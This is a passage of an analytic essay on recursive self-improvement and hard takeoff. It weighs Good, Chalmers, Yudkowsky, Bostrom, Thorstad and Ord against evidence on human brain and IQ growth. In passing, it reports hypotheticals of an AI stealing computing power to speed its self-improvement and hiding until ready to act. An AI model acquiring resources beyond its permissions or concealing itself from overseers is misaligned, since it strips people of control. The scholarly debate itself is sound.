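# Must machine intelligence grow faster than human cognition? Recursive self-improvement, hard takeoff and the limits of optimisation

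## What the claim says and what a growth rate of intelligence is

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or its successor, and the improved system is better at making the next improvement. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that this process would make machine intelligence grow faster than human intelligence can. Machine intelligence would then surpass human intelligence, perhaps within months, and might keep growing without limit. The main counterargument comes from optimisation, the search for the best value of some quantity. A search method can improve very fast and still reach a point it cannot get past. Both sides could be right, because machine intelligence could grow faster than human intelligence and still reach a limit.

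The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good (1965), who imagined in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explains why the process would repeat: if people built the first such machine, and it designs better than people do, then it can design a machine better than itself, and the same reasoning applies to that machine.

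"Unquestionably" is a strong word for what the passage supports, which is a sequence of machines, each better than the one before. Good's premises don't determine how large the steps are or how long each one takes. Chalmers himself raises the possibility that a 10 per cent gain in intelligence yields only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Compounded, those gains would level off at about 21 per cent above the intelligence of the people who started the sequence, even if it never ended.

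Recursive self-improvement is a mechanism that may or may not lead to an intelligence explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses the term whether people still do almost all the work or AI does all of it, and whether the gains quickly fizzle out or explode. On that usage, AI systems that help write the code for new AI systems are already a minor instance.

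A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human ability to far above it, too quick for society to react. *AI takeoff*, an entry on the online forum LessWrong, says a hard takeoff lasts "minutes, days, or months" and a soft one years or decades. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He thinks only a slow takeoff would let governments and other institutions respond. A three-month rise, which few legislatures could do much about, would be hard by the first scheme and moderate by the second.

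The dispute continues. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (November 2026) sets Good's passage beside current claims about AI systems that write most of their makers' code, and asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. He objects that recent gains lie in tasks whose answers a program can check, and that progress on these tasks need not bring the other abilities a system would need to improve itself. He compares a closed loop of self-improvement to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker.

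### Four propositions

People who predict an intelligence explosion tend to assert several things together:

1. Machines think faster than people.
2. The ability of machines grows at a higher rate than human ability.
3. That growth has no bound.
4. The rise from human ability to far above it is sudden.

A machine can think fast without getting any better. A chess program running on a processor a thousand times faster than its rival's has an advantage, but if nobody changes the program or the processor, it will be no stronger next year. Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which faster processors design still faster ones, and holds that either could in principle occur without the other. Fast thinking affects the growth of intelligence only if research speeds up when researchers think faster. An early argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky relies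 on that premise.

The claim compares growth rates, so it must specify what is growing on the human side. This could be the brain as an organ, one person's abilities over a lifetime, or the joint problem-solving of a civilisation, and there is no reason to expect all three to grow at the same rate. A higher rate for machines also does not guarantee a sudden rise. If human ability grew at 2 per cent a year and machine ability at 4 per cent, machine ability would still take about 117 years to grow a hundredfold.

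Growth can be sudden without being endless. In Salvaggio's microphone example, the howl builds up in a moment but gets no louder than the amplifier allows. Chalmers defines the "core sense" of a technological singularity as Good's recursive mechanism, whether or not anything goes to infinity, and Ord doubts that anyone working on the subject believes intelligence would. Running ordinary AI research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of its progress, would produce a decade's advance every year, which Ord thinks could already be dangerous.

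### Levels, rates and shapes

The *level* of an ability is how much of it a system has at a given time. The *absolute rate* is the amount it gains per unit of time, and the *proportional rate* is that gain divided by the level. Thorstad (2024) illustrates the difference in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Going from 1 to 2 units of intelligence is the same proportional growth as going from 2 to 4 in the same time, but the same absolute growth as going from 2 to 3. "Growth rate" without a qualifier normally means the proportional rate.

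Five patterns of growth recur in the debate. A is the level of ability, t is time, k and K are positive constants, and dA/dt is the absolute rate of growth. The logarithm in the third row assumes that A starts above 1.

| Pattern | Equation | Proportional rate | Levels reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | dA/dt = k | falls as A rises | every level, given time |
| Exponential | dA/dt = kA | constant | every level, given time |
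| Super-exponential | dA/dt = kA log A | keeps rising | every level, given time |
| Singular | dA/dt = kA² | rises without limit before a fixed date | every level before that date |
| Logistic | dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K) | falls towards zero | nothing above K |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. In super-exponential growth the factor keeps increasing, as in Ord's example of a measure that rises 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. Singular growth is the extreme form. If ability in the table's equation starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, it reaches 2 after six months, 10 after about eleven months, and 100 less than four days before the end of the year, when the equation no longer gives a finite value. Ord argues that a real improvement loop could follow such a curve only if the time for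 each turn shrank rapidly towards zero.

Logistic growth starts out almost exactly like exponential growth because the extra factor, 1 − A/K, is close to 1 while A is small. The factor shrinks as A nears the ceiling K, so the graph of A against time is a stretched S.

Thorstad uses these distinctions to show how much the prediction of an explosion assumes. Exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms, and it can be slow. At 2 per cent a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years, and even with a doubling every two years it takes twenty. Most authors have therefore turned to hyperbolic growth, the most common kind of singular growth. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad is right that this is a very strong assumption, but a hard takeoff does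 not require it, because exponential growth can also be fast. If intelligence doubled every week, it would grow a thousandfold in ten weeks.

### A fast machine and a slow civilisation

Suppose that a machine starts with an ability of 1, at first doubles about once a week, and follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100. Its level after t weeks is

A(t) = 100 / (1 + 99 × 2^(−t)).

After one week it is at 1.98, and after four it is at about 14. It passes 50 during the seventh week, when its absolute growth peaks at about 17 points a week. After about 13 weeks it reaches 99 and has almost nothing left to gain. Its proportional growth rate falls throughout, starting on the first day.

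By comparison, a civilisation that also starts at 1 and grows by 2 per cent a year needs about 233 years to reach 100. The machine's proportional growth rate is initially roughly 1,800 times the civilisation's, but it drops below the civilisation's rate in the eighteenth week and stays below it permanently. If nothing bounds the civilisation, it passes the machine in its third century and reaches twice the machine's ceiling about 35 years later.

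So a much higher growth rate does not entail unbounded growth. But the ceiling in this example offers little reassurance. The machine goes from 1 to 99 in a single season, which is a hard takeoff by LessWrong's definition if 1 is human level. It then stays ahead for more than two hundred years, so the eventual crossing makes no practical difference to someone living in the fourteenth week.

Good's conclusion therefore depends more on how high the ceiling is than on whether there is one. Advocates generally have a large gap in mind. Chalmers defines superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, and Thorstad cites two other writers whose minimum is two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. Ord describes several limits that might stop the growth. Some are remote. Even a perfect reasoner, for example, would have to run experiments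 to learn about the world, and could still lose a sufficiently unbalanced game. Others may be close, such as a lack of training data for certain skills or a defect in the AI that begins the process. An explosion that ended at a remote limit would vindicate Good, though it would be finite, but one that ended at a near limit might be hard to tell from ordinary progress.

Early measurements do little to settle which it will be. In its first three weeks the machine in the example reaches 1.98, 3.88 and 7.48, where an unbounded exponential would have reached 2, 4 and 8. Any realistic measurement error would make the two indistinguishable. Thorstad gives world population as a case where forecasters made this mistake. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations projection he cites levels off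 at around 11 billion by 2100. He concludes that advocates must show that rapid growth will last through many orders of magnitude, and a record of rapid growth so far cannot show that. Ord accepts that such curves flatten, but adds that a model can fit only a short stretch of time and still cover a very large range of ability. This is compatible with Thorstad's point, since Ord is describing what remains possible and Thorstad is assessing what the evidence supports.

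### What the numbers measure

All of this assumes that ability can be measured as a number, and the choice of measure can change the kind of growth. Ord gives the example of chess, where players' strength is usually given in Elo points. Reports often describe chess programs as improving linearly because they have gained points at a roughly steady pace. But Elo points are the logarithm of an underlying measure of strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths equals the odds that one beats the other. On the usual scale, a 400-point difference corresponds to odds of ten to one. A program that gains 100 points a year is therefore improving linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 78 per cent a year.

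The share of games that the program wins follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 per cent. If it starts level with its opponent and draws are ignored, it wins 91 per cent of games after four years, 99 per cent after eight and 99.9 per cent after twelve. The same record of play therefore shows linear, exponential or bounded growth, depending on the measure.

A proportional growth rate hardly makes sense for Elo points, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Going from 2,000 to 2,100 looks like 5 per cent growth and going from 3,000 to 3,100 like 3.3 per cent, but a different zero would change both figures. Many test scores for AI systems have the same problem. Thorstad has it in mind when he asks what notion of intelligence could make it true that artificial agents have become thirty-three million times more intelligent in fifty years. That is the result of doubling every two years,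 and it is easier to believe of computer hardware than of intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if the argument for an explosion works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled one, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with intuitive judgements of intelligence. This is reasonable, but it leaves a good deal to intuition.

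Ord shows that whether growth is super-exponential can depend on whether one uses a measure or its logarithm. Whether growth is singular, meaning that it goes to infinity by a certain date, does not depend on that choice, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity. However, a singularity in one measure does not appear in another that has a maximum. For example, a system's average time between mistakes can go to infinity without paradox, because this only means that its reliability has reached 100 per cent.

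The order of players by strength and the dates on which one overtook another are the most robust measures, because they stay the same under any rescaling that keeps better players above worse ones. The safest way to state how sudden progress is, therefore, is to give the time between two levels of human performance, such as matching a typical professional at a task and beating everyone alive at it. The result applies only to that task, and the same system may take weeks to get from one level to the other on one task and decades on another.

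## The case that machine intelligence must grow faster than human cognition

Yudkowsky gave the best-known version of the case in December 2008, in an online debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He expected that some AI system would, within weeks or even hours, become far more capable than anything else and start producing advances that would take people decades. He argued that a machine able to rewrite itself would keep improving the process that made it more intelligent, whereas the processes behind every earlier rise in intelligence or knowledge had hardly changed.

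He describes the past as a chain. Natural selection produced the algorithms by which human brains learn and reason. People used those brains to work out general methods of inquiry, such as experimental science. They used those methods to learn about gravity, and used that knowledge to build bridges. Each link affects the later ones but hardly ever the earlier ones. A good bridge may help feed more engineers, for example, but it doesn't change how their neurons store memories. Natural selection, a process of roughly constant power, improved brains at a steady or slightly rising pace over millions of years. Brains of roughly constant design then added to knowledge exponentially, or a little faster.

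If someone asks a sufficiently advanced AI to write a chess program, the AI uses what it knows, much as a human programmer would, and is the same AI afterwards. But if the task is to find a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, and the AI itself uses such an algorithm, it can install the improvement and start its next task with a better memory. For Yudkowsky, this change to the intelligence doing the work separates a self-rewriting machine from a civilisation that invents farming and can then support more inventors. Hanson replied that earlier inventions had also opened new channels of growth, and according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano took up Hanson's side of the argument in 2018.

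A bond shows how the loop changes growth. If it pays $10 a year and the owner spends the money, total receipts follow y = mt, where t is the time in years and m is 10, and reach $300 after thirty years. If the owner uses each payment to buy more bonds, the income depends on the amount already held, so dy/dt = my, where m is now a fraction per year. The holding then grows exponentially, as the starting sum times e^(mt). A $100 holding that earns 10 per cent, compounded annually, gains about $1,645 in thirty years. Yudkowsky used such equations to explain why he would not extrapolate from a past that lacked the loop. He didn't think that anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving them.

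The labels on his two historical curves are less certain than the summary suggests. In 2006, in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, a message to the SL4 mailing list, he had already replaced "exponential" with "accelerating" to describe the growth of human culture, and he doubted that hominid evolution had accelerated at all over the last seven million years. In a 2008 postscript he made a similar correction, writing that production has clearly grown exponentially but that the growth of knowledge is harder to describe. These corrections don't undermine the feedback argument, which needs only the premise that brains stayed much the same while knowledge grew. They weaken his case more when he uses the same history as evidence about returns.

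Computer chips illustrate the loop. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalls asking the inventor Ray Kurzweil why his chart showed computing power growing at its historical pace even after a $1,000 computer had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines were what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky thought the pace should depend on the engineers' speed. If engineers working at a constant speed double the speed of chips every 18 months, then engineers who themselves run on the chips should need 18 months for the first doubling, 9 for the second and 4.5 for the third. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 36 months, at which point the speed would be infinite.

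Yudkowsky doesn't believe that figure, which depends on each turn of the loop taking half as long as the last. Ord expects any such shortening to stop. Yudkowsky makes only the weaker prediction that engineers who get faster should beat a trend set by engineers working at a constant speed.

### Speed, copies, hardware and code

Advocates also point to the physical advantages a machine would have over the brain. Neurons fire between 2 and 200 times a second, and their signals travel at 1 to 100 metres a second, less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky infers that physics allows thought at least a million times faster than ours, without quantum computers or other exotic hardware. At that speed, a year of thinking would take 31 seconds, and the period from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing would take about 21 hours.

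The estimate covers only thinking that doesn't have to wait for the outside world. The writer Kevin Kelly objects that slower processes would soon hold up progress, according to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter on takeoff speed in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Even without such delays, a fixed speed-up multiplies the pace of research only once. Yudkowsky himself expects better algorithms to matter more than speed, and remarks that the planet's dominant species doesn't have the fastest neurons.

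The second advantage is copying. People can pass on what they know but not the mental machinery they think with, and a new researcher takes more than twenty years to raise and educate. Anyone with enough computers can copy a trained program in far less time. Hanson modelled an economy in which computers run emulations of human brains, so that buying a computer amounts to hiring a skilled worker. The model economy doubled in months, although nobody in it was smarter than people are now. Copying could therefore make a civilisation's output grow faster without making anyone smarter.

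Yudkowsky gives limited weight to an AI's ability to copy itself, because he thinks more minds are a poor substitute for better ones. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees don't add up to one human. Garry Kasparov won a chess game against "the World", a crowd that voted on its moves over the internet. Yudkowsky would rather have one very large mind than a thousand scientists who exchange papers, an option people have never had. Hominid brains took five million years to grow about fivefold, whereas he suggests that a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

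He also describes how extra hardware could start a stalled loop. An AI running on a thousand processors might need fifty years to carry out the improvements it has already identified. If it then rents or steals ten thousand times as much computing power, and this makes its work only ten times as fast, the fifty years become five, and every later improvement to its code applies to a much larger machine. In his view, an AI with a stupid algorithm would gain little, however large the computer.

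The last advantage is that a machine can read and edit its own code, whereas neuroscientists still understand the brain poorly. In the 2008 discussion, one commenter objected that a mind is a tangle of interlocking parts and that an AI operating on itself would mostly produce dead AIs. Others replied that engineers replace components of telephone switches while the switches are running. Yudkowsky conceded that a badly organised AI, without insight into its own workings, would probably gain little from self-improvement. Another commenter suggested that the code of a working AI might be short and already well optimised, and that the mind itself might consist of a vast number of learned numerical values that even the AI couldn't interpret. This difficulty now looks more serious, because it describes today's large neural networks fairly well. Their developers can easily change the training program,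 but they can't read the resulting network line by line and correct it.

### Returns on better brains

These advantages would count for little if each gain in ability took ten times as much work as the one before. That may happen, since in many search problems exponentially more computing power brings only a linear improvement. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that puts an amount of work w into improving itself gets back log w. If it reinvests that return, it gets log(w + log w), and so on. With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first return is 6.908, the second is 6.915, and all later ones also round to 6.915. Yudkowsky calls this outcome an "intelligence fizzle".

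His main evidence against a fizzle is the evolution of the human brain. Humans have about four times the cortical volume of chimpanzees and six times the prefrontal cortex, and in many respects they get more than four times the results. He warns against crediting this to size. Selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if a scaled-up *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, evolution would probably have produced one much sooner. Most of the difference must therefore lie in better algorithms. But human intelligence did not require a brain a hundred times as large, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

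Moreover, evolution achieved this with crude methods. By Yudkowsky's figures, a mutation that confers a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population of a hundred thousand, whereas a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day. If blind search got steady returns from improving brains, researchers who understand what they are changing and get better at it as they go should do much better.

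This is a good argument against the bleakest view of returns, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens beyond the human level, where the fossil record stops. Yudkowsky notes that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over hominid history. If so, steady progress came from increasing selection pressure, as it would under diminishing returns. He also notes that nobody exists to record the failure on planets where intelligence never evolved, so our own history may make evolving intelligence seem easier than it is. For levels above ours, he argues instead that nobody has given a reason why building minds should become sharply harder just past the human level. People can barely multiply three-digit numbers in their heads, which suggests to him that our design leaves plenty of room for improvement.

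The record of computer chess supports both sides. With a fixed program, exponentially more computing power brings only a linear gain in Elo points. But the 2013 paper gives Deep Blue, the machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, a rating of about 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations a second, and a later program, Deep Rybka 3, a rating of 3,202 on 2.4 billion. Those ratings make the later program about an 18 to 1 favourite, with a fifth of the computing power. Better software made up for the poor returns on hardware. However, human programmers wrote that software, and the program's skill at chess did not help them write it.

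### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom brings effort and difficulty together in one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, whoever supplies it. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system more intelligent. The rate on the left of the equation is absolute. Recalcitrance depends on the method. Better diet and public health have steeply diminishing returns, and the world's organisations put a vast effort into improving themselves but become only a couple of per cent more productive each year. Recalcitrance might be low for AI. Researchers might be missing only one insight, a machine that reads quickly could absorb what people have already written, and its owners could buy more hardware.

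Bostrom expects optimisation power to rise in two stages. First, machines attract interest and investment when they reach the human level. Later they reach what he calls the crossover, after which most of the system's improvement comes from the system itself. From then on, making the machine more intelligent also increases the optimisation power applied to improving it. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he doesn't exclude a slow one.

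After the crossover, the pattern of growth depends on how recalcitrance changes. Suppose the machine supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance doubles every time intelligence doubles, the two cancel and growth is only linear. If recalcitrance declines, growth is faster than exponential. The equation is true by definition, so it is compatible with all three outcomes.

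*Superintelligence 6* goes through the argument step by step and finds it weak, especially where it assumes that the crossover is close or that growth will already be explosive before then. One example is a company that improves its own tools. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its staff spent half a per cent of their working time on searches, they would save 0.05 per cent of their time. This feedback loop exists but is far too weak to notice, and it would become strong only if the company's products did most of its employees' work.

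The same guide questions whether a surge of interest would speed up research as much as Bostrom supposes. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, yet several measures of progress in the field responded surprisingly little. This was a quick look at one case, chosen for convenience. The objection to the easy gains is stronger. If reading the internet and buying hardware are so useful, and neither requires human-level intelligence, a project would have done both before reaching that level. Developers of language models trained their systems on a large part of the public internet long before anyone could call those systems superintelligent.

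### The argument from fixed minds

People in forum debates often make a simpler version of the case. They argue that human ability grows at a fixed rate because people can't rewrite their own minds, but a machine can rewrite its own, so its growth rate isn't fixed and it must overtake us.

One such exchange began with an essay defending a slow takeoff. It imagined an AI that matches the entire community of AI researchers in 2080, after eighty years of research. Each year the AI adds one year's worth of progress to those eighty, a growth rate of 1.25 per cent and a doubling time of about 56 years. A commenter objected that the rate itself would climb, to 2.5 per cent in the second year and 6 per cent in the third, so that the AI would double its ability in about five years. Another reader asked why the rate would change if growth is proportional to ability. The commenter admitted that he had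 put it badly and said he had meant that early improvements would make later ones easier. The reader replied that diminishing returns would make later ones harder, and that it wasn't obvious which effect would be stronger.

The correction also applies to Yudkowsky's bond, because its proportional growth rate is the constant m. This kind of feedback gives a machine exponential growth, which the world economy already has. Whether the machine grows faster than the economy depends on the size of m, which we can't infer from the existence of the feedback loop.

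The simple argument's premise about humans also fails, at least for civilisation. Yudkowsky observes that human output was already growing exponentially in 2000 BC and in AD 1600, but with much longer doubling times than today. Brains were essentially the same then, but people used them differently, and he credits science and the division of labour with speeding up progress. An engineer also produces more designs with a computer than with a pad of paper. Growth can therefore speed up a great deal while the brain stays the same. The premise holds for the brain itself, but an argument that machines will outgrow neurons does not yet show that they will outgrow people who use computers.

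### Peter out or explode

Yudkowsky's own conclusion is more guarded than the forum version. He says that when a process that is good at improving other things starts to improve itself, it should either peter out or explode. A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, is one example of petering out. It can optimise its own code and run perhaps 50 per cent faster, but after that it stops improving. Another is EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, which modified some of its own rules of thumb. The new rules made a few further modifications before the process stopped. Steady improvement, Yudkowsky argues, would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. A summary of the argument, reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*, puts the chance of anything resembling human-scale progress at "unbelievably low".

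This is a disjunction, so it doesn't show that machine intelligence must grow faster than human cognition. If a self-improvement loop can stall, a machine can improve itself and still grow more slowly than a civilisation, or stop growing altogether. In 2013 Yudkowsky used the disjunction to argue for a prediction. Some AI designs may stall and others may need centuries, but people will keep trying new ones until they find one that takes off, and the slow ones will then be irrelevant. That makes it likely that some machine will eventually outgrow us, provided that such a design exists and human researchers can find it.

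The middle is so narrow because, if each improvement makes possible another one k times as large, progress is steady only when k is very close to 1. If k is 0.9, all the gains together never exceed ten times the first, but if k is 1.1, the fiftieth gain after the first is 117 times as large as the first. Yudkowsky takes the letter k from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor produces, though he says he doesn't mean to argue by analogy.

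The reactor he describes also shows that k alone does not determine how fast growth is. In the first man-made chain reaction, at Chicago in December 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay, and without them k would have been below 1. Had k been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same k can therefore produce growth rates that differ by a factor of 1,200, depending on how long each generation takes. An AI whose gains grew by 2 per cent per turn, with one turn a year, would be exploding in the mathematical sense but growing about as fast as an ordinary economy.

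Yudkowsky's 2013 scheme includes such a case, an "intelligence combustion" between the fizzle and the explosion, in which k is slightly above 1 and AI gradually speeds up the world economy. He attributes this view to Hanson. He still thinks an explosion more likely, partly because an AI could choose investments with quick returns. A gain of 0.1 per cent in an hour, reinvested every hour, multiplies the stake by more than 6,000 in a year, far more than an investment that returns a hundredfold gain over the same year. An AI would therefore rewrite its software before it built chip factories. He accepts that these software gains would reach a ceiling at some point, but argues that the AI would by then be capable enough to obtain better hardware.

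### Goetz's objections

Phil Goetz, a commenter in the 2008 debate, called the narrow middle the most important and controversial claim in the argument. He found it convincing only if the process has no negative feedback, meaning a brake that gets stronger as growth proceeds. His example of such feedback was continued research on a single problem, such as curing cancer or making chips faster, which needs exponentially growing resources to maintain a constant output. An AI that keeps studying how to improve itself is also working on one problem, so its returns should be logarithmic.

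Yudkowsky asked for an example of a brake other than diminishing returns, which he thought history had nearly ruled out. His own example was that bureaucracies expand in good times and slow economic growth. But he blamed this on human stupidity and conflicting incentives, and saw no reason why an AI wouldn't remove the obstacle. Another comment argued that the obstacle might return at every level. A tribesman who heard about good government might expect it to solve all of society's problems, yet societies grow more complicated until they again reach the limit of what they can manage. A smarter AI would likewise have a more complicated mind to improve.

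Michael Vassar, who took Goetz's criticism more seriously than Hanson's, disputed the chip example. Spending on chip-making has grown exponentially, but the number of components on a chip has doubled faster than the spending, which means increasing returns. He added that the answer depends on the measure, since the same effort brings diminishing returns if a chess program is judged by how many moves ahead it can look. The chess example weakens Yudkowsky's claim that history had nearly ruled out diminishing returns. Yudkowsky's own 2013 survey also weakens it. He noted there that the number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but that it is doubtful whether the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He concluded that no single law of returns covers all the cases.

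Goetz also objected to Yudkowsky's confidence. Yudkowsky had said that a takeoff would be too irregular for anyone to predict mathematically, and Goetz asked how he could then know that a gradual one was unlikely. Goetz was willing to grant that an explosion was probable, but he thought that calling it almost inevitable required equations with actual numbers, or at least a lower bound on the growth curve. Yudkowsky replied that predicting the course of a takeoff and judging a gradual one unlikely were different problems. Astronomers may be unable to predict exactly where the asteroid Apophis will go and still be able to estimate the size of the small region it must pass through to hit the Earth. The speeds at which people live and work are a similarly small region among all possible speeds, and there is no particular reason for an AI's speed to fall within it.

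The comparison supports his argument less than it seems to. Astronomers can turn the size of that region into a probability because they have measured the asteroid's orbit and know the laws that govern it, but nobody has a comparable distribution over the paths a self-improving AI might take. Goetz also pointed out that the AI would start inside the region. Human researchers would do all the work on it at first, possibly for many years, and for a time after that it would still need people to build its parts.

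They also disagreed about how much warning people would have. Goetz said that without a quantitative model one couldn't allow for a takeoff of an hour or a day and exclude one of six months. Vassar thought that six months was already an unlikely upper estimate, and that people would be unable to react even then, because the AI could stay hidden until it was ready to act. But Goetz argued from Yudkowsky's own account that if the real explosion can't begin until an AI can do AI theory as well as human researchers, people might have years or decades to see it coming.

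## How fast human cognition grows

Yudkowsky's argument depends on the brain having stayed much the same while knowledge grew, which can be partly checked against fossil skulls. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, combined fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 fossils spanning 3.2 million years. In the broad lineage leading to modern humans, brain volume grew by about 52 per cent per million years. At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 million years and grows by about 0.00004 per cent a year.

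Researchers disagree about how steady this growth was. Gingerich finds two periods of increase, from 2 to 1.5 million years ago and from 700,000 to 10,000 years ago, each after a long standstill. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* puts the total increase at fourfold in about seven million years and describes standstills as common. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) account for body mass and the evolutionary relationships between species, and find that brains grew gradually within species, faster in the later ones. They consider this acceleration consistent with a feedback loop in which bigger brains and richer culture or technology favoured each other. If so, the later links in Yudkowsky's chain did affect an earlier one, though only at the pace of natural selection.

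Two studies find no growth in human brain size over most or all of the last 300,000 years, although in Püschel and colleagues' model, brain size relative to body mass is still rising in *Homo sapiens*. In 2021, DeSilva and colleagues claimed that human brains started to shrink about 3,000 years ago. Villmoare and Grabowski averaged the same skulls by century in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction* (2022) and found no trend. The original team objected in *Human brains have shrunk* (2023) that this method gives one odd skull from a sparse century as much weight as hundreds from a well-sampled one. The team's revised data show no trend until about 10,000 years ago, and then a fall of 100 to 150 cubic centimetres from an average of 1,458.

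Almost any machine that improves at all will grow faster than the human brain has. A program that got 1 per cent better every century would be growing about 240 times as fast as the brain did over Gingerich's three million years, but that would still be too slow to count as an explosion.

Growth rates also depend heavily on the length of the period measured. *Trends in Intracranial and Cerebral Volumes of Framingham Heart Study Participants* reports that people born in the 1970s have 7 per cent more room inside their skulls than people born in the 1930s, and greater height explains only a small part of the difference. The yearly rate of increase is about 4,000 times the rate in the fossil record. Better nutrition and health are more likely causes than genes. Gingerich estimates that the typical change from one generation to the next was roughly 1,400 times the long-run average, because most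 short-term changes cancel out. So a few months of rapid progress in AI are not directly comparable with three million years of evolution.

Brain volume is a crude measure of ability. *Homo floresiensis*, a small human species from Indonesia, made sophisticated tools with a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. A great ape's brain is about the same size. Skulls can show that the brain stopped growing, but not whether its wiring kept improving.

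### One person, and one generation after another

An individual's abilities follow something like a logistic curve. Children's vocabulary, memory and reasoning grow faster than any adult's for years, then level off. Mental speed and the ability to solve unfamiliar problems begin to decline fairly early in adulthood, while vocabulary and general knowledge often keep growing into late middle age. IQ scores don't show this curve because they compare people with others of the same age, so someone can score 100 at both ten and forty despite having learnt a great deal in between.

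Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, according to two large meta-analyses cited in *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it systematically in the 1980s. *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)* puts the worldwide gain at about 30 points between 1909 and 2013.

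Like Elo points, IQ points have no natural zero, so a gain of three points a decade can't be expressed as a percentage growth rate. But 15 points are defined as one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. After a gain of 30 points, the average person of 2013 would have outscored about 98 per cent of people in 1909. On that test, a machine that went from average to the top 2 per cent in less than a century would have improved faster than people did.

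Rising test scores may mean that people have become better at particular skills without becoming better at everything. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* cautions that higher scores on standardised tests need not mean that younger generations are smarter in practice. *To g or Not to g?* studied 1,187 American children tested between 1957 and 1999 and found that the gains on individual subtests did not correspond to how strongly each subtest reflects general ability. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that Austrian scores rose between 2005 and 2018 while the general factor, the tendency of people who do well on one kind of task to do well on others, became weaker.

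The gains have also slowed or reversed in several countries. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites a review that found falling scores in seven European countries among people tested between 1975 and 2012. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* reports that among applicants to be Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers, scores rose on all twelve subtests from 1992 to 2007, but verbal analogies showed a net loss by 2016. If schooling, nutrition and medicine drove the rise, they may already have had most of their effect, which would explain a plateau better than a fall.

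Norwegian conscripts' arithmetic and vocabulary scores, which dropped sharply after the mid-1990s, suggest another cause. One explanation in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries* is that people now leave calculation to digital tools and that the vocabulary tests have gone out of date. A society in which everyone carries a calculator can still do long division, even if individuals have lost the ability to do it themselves.

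### A civilisation that compounds its knowledge

*Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* points out that technology advanced extremely slowly for almost all of the 200,000 years that anatomically modern humans have existed. Settled farming, metalworking, writing and cities all arrived within the last 10,000 years, although human brains were already much the same size before then.

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), by the economist Michael Kremer, offers an explanation that depends on the number of brains. In the first of the model's two parts, technology limits population. With land fixed, output is Ap^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is less than 1 because each extra worker adds less than the one before. Population grows until income per head falls to a subsistence level, so better technology leads to more people rather than higher income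 per head. The growth rate of population therefore equals the growth rate of technology divided by 1 − α.

Second, each person has the same chance of inventing something, and an invention costs no more if a million people use it than if ten do. Technology therefore grows at the rate gp, where g is research productivity per person. Putting the two parts together gives

dp/dt = [g / (1 − α)] × p².

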